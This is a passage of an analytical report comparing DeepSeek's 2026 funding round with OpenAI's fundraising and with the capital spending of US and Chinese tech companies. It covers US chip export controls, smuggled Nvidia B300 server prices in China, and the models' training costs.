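The round is also very large compared with what DeepSeek has spent so far. Its reported revenue and loss for January to July imply costs of about 1.19 billion yuan, or 170 million a month. At that rate the second round would last about 50 years. Accounts spread the cost of servers over several years, so DeepSeek may have paid out more cash than this. Even so, it must be planning to spend far more than it has until now.

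Larger models are one reason. An industry analyst quoted in the Shanghai Securities News report believes DeepSeek is already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The analyst expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion next year, and a few to have about 10 trillion. Spending on computing could then rise several times over. These are one outsider's estimates, and DeepSeek did not comment on the reports.

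### Which chips DeepSeek can get

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the restrictions cover the B300. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had made clear that a company needs a licence if its headquarters or parent is in a restricted country, wherever the company is registered, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). DeepSeek therefore cannot avoid this requirement by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

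Renting chips abroad was easier until November. A Chinese company could send its work over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia without any chip entering China. Nvidia began to limit this by setting its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Then the US export control agency, BIS, announced a rule meant to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

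The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes how it works:

- Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. On Nvidia's published speeds, a few hundred B300 chips would reach that.
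- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites.
- Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, unless the final user is a qualifying company with US headquarters.

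Sellers quickly responded by offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers, three people told CNBC (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). The price of renting a B300 rose by almost 10% in China after mid-November, but fell in the US from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*).

Those rents show how much the rule could cost a company like DeepSeek. If $7.19 is the price of one chip for an hour, an eight-chip server costs this much to rent for a year:

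$7.19 × 8 × 24 × 365 = about $504,000

A smuggled server now costs about $3 million in China, as much as renting one for six years at the US price, and the buyer still has to house and power it. DeepSeek has not disclosed how much computing it rents abroad, if any, but a company that can no longer rent abroad has to turn to a far more expensive market.

China's own policy also discourages companies from buying Nvidia chips. The authorities have tightened supervision of the high-end chip trade and encourage buyers to choose domestic chips, 快科技 writes. People who deal in smuggled servers risk prosecution under both countries' laws, according to *倒卖B300*, 财经杂志's investigation of the Shenzhen market. That risk matters to a company with state shareholders that is about to apply for a stock market listing.

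Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said it expected to cut the price of the larger version, V4-Pro, once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year. That suggests it intends to use Huawei's chips at least to run finished models. Moving training to them is harder. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Huawei's chips have improved since then, so that attempt is weak evidence of what DeepSeek can do now.

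A Huawei chip can be a better purchase in China than a faster Nvidia B300. Huawei gives the Ascend 950 a speed of about 1 petaflop (a million billion calculations a second) at 8-bit precision, and the B300's speed is about 4.5 petaflops by Nvidia's figures. At the October price of 17 million yuan a server, each B300 chip costs about 2.1 million yuan. The Ascend would give more calculations for the money at any price below 470,000 yuan, and Huawei is unlikely to charge nearly that much. But DeepSeek would need over four times as many chips, with more electricity and cabling, and Huawei's production is limited.

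The largest Chinese buyers, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, have also started to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. DeepSeek will compete with all three for the same supply.

### A worked example

The price of a B300 server in China roughly tripled between April and October 2026, based on quotes collected by 财经杂志. In late November the top price was $3.4 million, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

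| Date (2026) | Price of one server in China (million yuan) | In dollars (million) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5–7 | 0.8–1.0 | 财经杂志 |
| Late June | over 8 | 1.2 | 快科技 |
| September | over 15 | 2.2 | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October | over 17 | 2.5 | 财经杂志 |
| Early November | 18.8 | 2.8 | Downing |
| Late November | up to 22.8 | up to 3.4 | Ferreira |
| Early December | 20.1 | 3.0 | 方 |

The June quote also makes it more plausible that chip prices helped double the size of the round. The price rose only 27% during the talks, according to The Information's figures, but it more than doubled from late June to October.

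Suppose DeepSeek spends 50 billion yuan, a little under half of the round, on B300 servers. 财经杂志 reports an October price of 17 million yuan per server in Shenzhen and a US factory price of about $550,000. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, 50 billion yuan is $7.46 billion.

In China: 50 billion ÷ 17 million = about 2,900 servers, or 23,500 chips

In the US: $7.46 billion ÷ $550,000 = about 13,600 servers, or 108,500 chips

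The US buyer gets 4.6 times as many servers as the Chinese buyer. At the December price of $3 million, the Chinese buyer gets about 2,500 servers and the ratio rises to 5.4. The US price is uncertain, and 快科技 puts it at about $400,000, which would widen the gap further.

The example's weakest assumption is that DeepSeek could buy thousands of servers at the price quoted for one. According to one rumour, the whole stock in Shenzhen was 1,000. A broker whom 财经杂志 followed spent nearly two months looking without completing a deal, and one seller would sell a server only if the buyer ordered eight more for later delivery. By December resellers had run out of B300s and were steering customers to older chips such as the H200, H100 and A100. An order for 2,900 servers would probably raise the price a lot, and sellers might not be able to fill it.

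The example also leaves out buildings, power and networking, which a buyer in either country must pay for. Nvidia refuses to service or support systems smuggled into China, so a Chinese buyer is also likely to lose more machines to faults. The figure of 2,900 is best treated as an upper limit on what 50 billion yuan could buy, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek plans such a purchase.

### Why DeepSeek might need less computing power

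DeepSeek became famous for the low training cost it reported for its V3 model. In its December 2024 technical report on the model, DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market before the US tightened its export rules.

The figure covers only the final training run. According to the report, it excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. It is calculated as if DeepSeek rented its chips, so it also excludes the price of buying them. Salaries and the cost of serving users are not included either. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in early 2025 that the servers available to DeepSeek had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. DeepSeek never confirmed that estimate, but both numbers can be right,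 because the servers can be used for much more than one training run.

DeepSeek has published a few cost details since then. In September 2025 it put the cost of turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000, which again covers only the training run. DeepSeek's description of V4-Pro makes it possible to estimate the cost of that model's main run. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly in proportion to both the number of parameters it uses at each step and the amount of text it learns from, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro uses 49 billion and learned from more than 32 trillion.

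(49 ÷ 37) × (32 ÷ 14.8) = 2.9

If each calculation cost the same as for V3, V4's training run cost about $16 million, or about 0.1% of a $15.8 billion round. The estimate is rough because V4's design and chips are different.

Two features of the models keep these costs down. The first is a design called a mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses just 3% of them at a time. The second is a way of handling long texts with less computation and memory. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation grows quickly as a text gets longer. V3.2, from late 2025, picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter and compares only those. V4 also compresses what it stores. DeepSeek reports that with a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation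 for each new token and 10% of its memory.

DeepSeek can therefore serve more customers from each chip than it could with its older models. An October update to its smaller model, V4.1 Flash, improved efficiency further, with shorter answers and lower costs for users, according to Global Times.

However, these reports compare DeepSeek's models with one another, not with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The US companies publish much less about how their models work, but they probably use similar methods. They can also read DeepSeek's reports and copy what is useful. Efficiency helps DeepSeek get by with fewer chips, but DeepSeek is unlikely to be the only company with that advantage.

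Efficient models do not remove the need for more chips either. A model that uses three times as many parameters at each step and learns from three times as much text needs nine times as much computing to train. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, and the $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of those experiments. A company with few chips has to try fewer ideas or wait longer for results.

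DeepSeek also needs more computing to serve customers as it grows. Its revenue is rising quickly, and because its prices are low, each dollar of revenue takes a lot of computing to earn. When it launched V4-Pro in April, it said a shortage of high-end computing was limiting how much demand it could serve. Lower costs can make such a shortage worse by attracting more use.

The second argument seems stronger for the next few years. Efficiency explains how DeepSeek produced good models on a small budget, but DeepSeek would not be building a large data centre or raising 50 times its annual running costs if it thought efficiency was enough.

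### What ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu spend

The closest Chinese counterpart to the US hyperscalers' $729 billion is the capital spending of China's large internet companies, among which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably spends the most. In August, Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance was considering raising its 2026 capital spending to $70 billion, more than double the 2025 total, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stayed good, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) reports that the company had already raised its 2026 budget by at least 25% in the spring, with a larger share for Chinese chips. ByteDance is private and declined to comment, and the $70 billion is still under discussion, so actual spending could be lower.

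ByteDance's borrowing makes a large increase plausible. According to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, the company had lined up a $29.6 billion bank loan in September, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's round, after first seeking $20 billion. The banks were still settling their shares of the loan, and Bloomberg's sources said only that the money was mainly for general corporate use.

Tencent is listed, and its figures are firmer. Its capital spending from July to September was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). That was more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). The total covers land, offices and intellectual property as well as computers and data centres.

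Part of that money paid for computing power that Tencent will receive later, and these advance payments reduced its free cash flow (韦, *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*, 2026). Tencent's managers said that payments were unusually high in the second and third quarters and should stay near their peak until the end of 2027 (Yicai Global, *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026). Spending at the third quarter's rate for three quarters would total 244 billion yuan, or about $36 billion. This is a reasonable estimate for all of 2026, because it probably overstates the second quarter but leaves out the first.

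The estimates for Alibaba and Baidu are rougher. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, or an average of $19 billion a year. It later said it would spend more, so $19 billion is probably low for 2026. Baidu has spent far less than the other three in recent years, and $2 billion is a rough estimate of its spending.

| Company | Capex in 2026 ($ billion) | Basis |
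|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | up to 70 | plan reported by Bloomberg |
| Tencent | about 36 | estimate from the third quarter |
| Alibaba | about 19 | yearly average of a three-year promise |
| Baidu | about 2 | rough allowance |
| Total | about 127 | |

The Chinese total is 17% of ICICI's figure of $729 billion for the five US companies, and 15–17% of the more likely US range of $765–830 billion. If ByteDance spent only half of the $70 billion, the Chinese total would fall to about $92 billion, or 11–12% of that range.

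TrendForce forecasts that nine companies will spend $957 billion, according to EconoTimes. Subtracting the same US range leaves $127–192 billion for the four Chinese companies. The lower end is more likely, because TrendForce seems to count the US companies' spending broadly. An estimate of $127 billion is therefore plausible, though it depends heavily on ByteDance.

The four Chinese companies may get less AI computing power for each dollar than their US rivals, but the difference should be much smaller than the fivefold gap in B300 prices. They spend much of their money on buildings, power and Chinese chips, which don't carry smugglers' markups. ByteDance has also built up computing capacity outside China, though the November rule makes that capacity harder to expand.

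DeepSeek's second round is about an eighth of what these four companies may spend in 2026. In three months, Tencent's capital spending alone was 77% of what DeepSeek raised. Tencent put 10 billion yuan into the round, which is about 11 days of capital spending at that rate. DeepSeek may benefit from this difference in scale if it can rent computing inside China from investors such as Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom instead of buying every server itself.

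## The three sums compared on several bases

DeepSeek's second round, at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), is smaller than the $20 billion OpenAI hopes to raise in its October round, but larger than what OpenAI had collected by the start of December. Either round would cover ten days or less of capital spending by the five US companies. The table uses these two amounts unless a row gives another figure for OpenAI.

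| Basis | DeepSeek | OpenAI | DeepSeek as a share or multiple of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, with OpenAI at its target | $15.8 billion | $20 billion | 79% |
| Round, with OpenAI at the money received | $15.8 billion | $11 billion | 144% |
| Compared with the company's previous round | 2.1 times | 0.16 times | opposite directions |
| Total for 2026 | $23.4 billion | up to $142 billion | 16% |
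| Share of the company sold | about 17% | 1.6% | 11 times |
| Compared with annualised revenue | 16 times | 0.4 times | 40 times |
| Days of US capex at $729 billion a year | 7.9 | 10.0 | 79% |
| Days of US capex at $830 billion a year | 6.9 | 8.8 | 79% |

### Face value

15.8 ÷ 20 = 79%

15.8 ÷ 11 = 144%

The ranking depends on whether OpenAI's round is counted as the $20 billion it wants or the $11 billion it has secured. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) also gives the $11 billion figure. DeepSeek's $15.8 billion is firmer than a target, though its investors may not have paid all of it yet.

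It is fairer to compare the money investors have signed for in each round than to compare what one company has raised with what the other hopes to raise. On that basis, DeepSeek's round was larger at the start of December. Its lead would be only 5% if OpenAI had raised $15 billion, as the post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced suggests. Starting from $11 billion, OpenAI would overtake DeepSeek by raising another $4.8 billion, a little over half of what it has left to raise.

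DeepSeek's first target, 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), was a quarter of OpenAI's original target of $30 billion. Its later target of about 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) was three-quarters of OpenAI's reduced target. The ratio rose more because DeepSeek roughly doubled its target than because OpenAI cut its own.

Nvidia's B300 servers cost roughly five times as much in China as in the United States, so DeepSeek's whole round would buy as many of them as $2.9–3.4 billion would buy there, or 15–17% of OpenAI's target. That share is too low as a general measure, since DeepSeek will also buy Chinese chips and pay Chinese salaries. But the face-value figure of 79% is probably too high, because it assumes that a dollar buys the same amount for both companies.

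### Change since the previous round

105.5 ÷ 51 = 2.1

20 ÷ 122 = 0.16, or about a sixth

EconoTimes describes DeepSeek's round as about twice its June raise, while Kitson contrasts the $122 billion OpenAI raised earlier in the year with its later difficulties. Together, these comparisons give the impression that investors were becoming more interested in DeepSeek and less interested in OpenAI.

The impression is partly right, but the March round is a poor comparison for the autumn one because all but about $12 billion of it came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The $11 billion OpenAI raised in the autumn nearly matches that remainder, and $20 billion would be two-thirds more. Most of the fall therefore reflects the absence of very large investments from OpenAI's suppliers.

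The doubling in DeepSeek's round size understates the increase in demand from outside investors. The second round is 2.1 times the size of the June round, but 3.4 times if Liang Wenfeng's own money is excluded from the June total.

The price of the shares moved quite differently from the size of the rounds. The change in price is the valuation before the new money divided by the valuation after the previous round:

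DeepSeek: 500 ÷ 351 = 1.42 (in billions of yuan)

OpenAI: (1,250 − 20) ÷ 852 = 1.44 (in billions of dollars)

Both companies asked new investors to pay a little over 40% more than investors in their previous rounds, DeepSeek after four months and OpenAI after about seven. (If OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money, its increase is 47%.) At the higher price, DeepSeek found more buyers than it wanted, while OpenAI found too few. This is better evidence of investors' appetite than the size of either company's previous round.

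### Total raised in 2026

DeepSeek: 51 + 105.5 = 156.5 billion yuan, or $23.4 billion

OpenAI: 122 + 20 = $142 billion

142 ÷ 23.4 = 6.1

OpenAI would raise about six times as much as DeepSeek over the year if it filled its autumn round and collected everything promised in March, but neither is certain. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, so it could receive that money this year only by reaching the milestone.

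Without Amazon's conditional money, and with only the $11 billion from the autumn, the gap is smaller:

122 − 35 + 11 = $98 billion

98 ÷ 23.4 = 4.2

OpenAI's cash balance suggests that it has received close to this lower total. It held over $100 billion at the end of September after burning about $25 billion this year. Even with $50 billion at the start of the year, it needed roughly $75 billion of new money to reach that balance, though it may have borrowed some of it. That is most of the $87 billion in the March round that did not depend on Amazon's conditions.

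DeepSeek's total also needs an adjustment if it is used to measure outside support, because 20 billion yuan of it, or 13% of what the company raised in the year, came from Liang. Excluding his money leaves $20.4 billion, and OpenAI's total is between 4.8 and 7 times that. His money still belongs in a measure of DeepSeek's resources, since the company can use it to buy computers just as it can use other investors' money.

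According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg linked DeepSeek's financing to its competition with leading US labs. The companies' fundraising totals for 2026 are a better guide to that competition than their autumn rounds, which were almost equal in size. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, nearly twice what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds combined. Even the yearly totals somewhat understate the funding gap, since they leave out about $60 billion that OpenAI raised before 2026. They also leave out High-Flyer's spending on DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's low costs so far suggest that this was much less.

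### Share of the company sold

OpenAI: 20 ÷ 1,250 = 1.6%

DeepSeek: 105.5 ÷ 605.5 = 17.4%

DeepSeek sold about 11 times as large a share of itself as OpenAI did to raise a similar sum. DeepSeek's registered stake of 17.3% is almost the same as the estimate of 17.4%. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026) puts the company's value at about $75 billion before the new money, which also implies a stake of 17.4%.

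This basis measures the share of the company that existing owners gave up for the money. At its own valuation, DeepSeek would have raised only about $1.4 billion by selling 1.6%. OpenAI would raise $216 billion by selling 17.3% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but its recent experience makes it very doubtful that it could find buyers at that price.

Comparing only one round from each company exaggerates the difference. In March OpenAI sold about 14% of itself, assuming that the $852 billion valuation included the new money and that all of the money arrives. After dilution, investors in OpenAI's March and autumn rounds would own about 16% of the company. Investors in DeepSeek's two rounds, excluding Liang, own about 25% of DeepSeek. Over the year, DeepSeek's outside investors therefore received a share about 1.5 times as large as OpenAI's investors did, compared with 11 times when only one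 round is counted. These percentages don't measure control, since nearly all of DeepSeek's new investors have no votes.

The share of a company sold also affects how reliable its valuation is. Investors have paid $11 billion for only 0.9% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the company has had trouble finding buyers for another 0.7% at the same price. 24/7 Wall St. nevertheless calls that valuation a new ceiling for comparing listed AI companies. DeepSeek's investors bought more than a sixth of the company, which is stronger evidence that a large group would accept its valuation.

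Compared with revenue, DeepSeek's round looks even larger. Liang told investors that revenue was running at $1 billion a year, so the round was about 16 times annual sales, and investors are paying almost entirely for future business. OpenAI's target was 0.4 times the $50 billion of annualised revenue it reported in September. But OpenAI's costs exceed its revenue, so the low ratio doesn't mean it needs investors less.

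### Days of capital spending

729 ÷ 365 = $2.0 billion a day

DeepSeek: 15.8 ÷ 2.0 = 7.9 days

OpenAI: 20 ÷ 2.0 = 10 days

The $11 billion that OpenAI has received would cover five and a half days of spending. These results change little with the capex estimate used. At $830 billion, the top of the more likely range for the five companies, spending is $2.27 billion a day and the two rounds equal 6.9 and 8.8 days. TrendForce's estimate of $957 billion, which EconoTimes reports for nine companies including four Chinese ones, is 31% higher than ICICI's and gives 6.0 and 7.6 days, about two days less for each round.

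Dividing both rounds by the same daily spending leaves the ratio between them at 79%, so this basis adds nothing to the comparison of DeepSeek with OpenAI. It only gives a sense of scale, and it makes both companies look smaller than they are, because it sets one company against five of the world's largest. Meta is a closer match, since it builds mostly for its own services. It spent $34.9 billion from July to September, or $0.38 billion a day:

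DeepSeek: 15.8 ÷ 0.38 = about 42 days

OpenAI: 20 ÷ 0.38 = about 53 days

DeepSeek's round could pay for about six weeks of Meta's capital spending, but it is large relative to DeepSeek's own costs, which were under $200 million from January to July.

Counting in days also treats a round as if the company would spend it at once. If DeepSeek spread the money over three years, a period chosen only for illustration, it would spend $5.3 billion a year, or 0.7% of ICICI's figure. OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 is about 6% of that figure. Comparing yearly spending with yearly spending is sounder, though cash burn includes wages, and OpenAI spends some of its money renting machines already counted in the five companies' capex. Because of that overlap, the three sums should not be added together.

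HedgeCo.Net, in *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, connects OpenAI's lower target with that week's doubts about whether hyperscalers' spending would earn enough. The $10 billion cut was a third of OpenAI's original target but only five days of the US companies' capex, and those companies' plans for 2026 barely changed. If investors' doubts were the cause, they affected OpenAI first because it has to find buyers for its shares each time it raises money, while the larger companies still pay for most of their building from their own sales.
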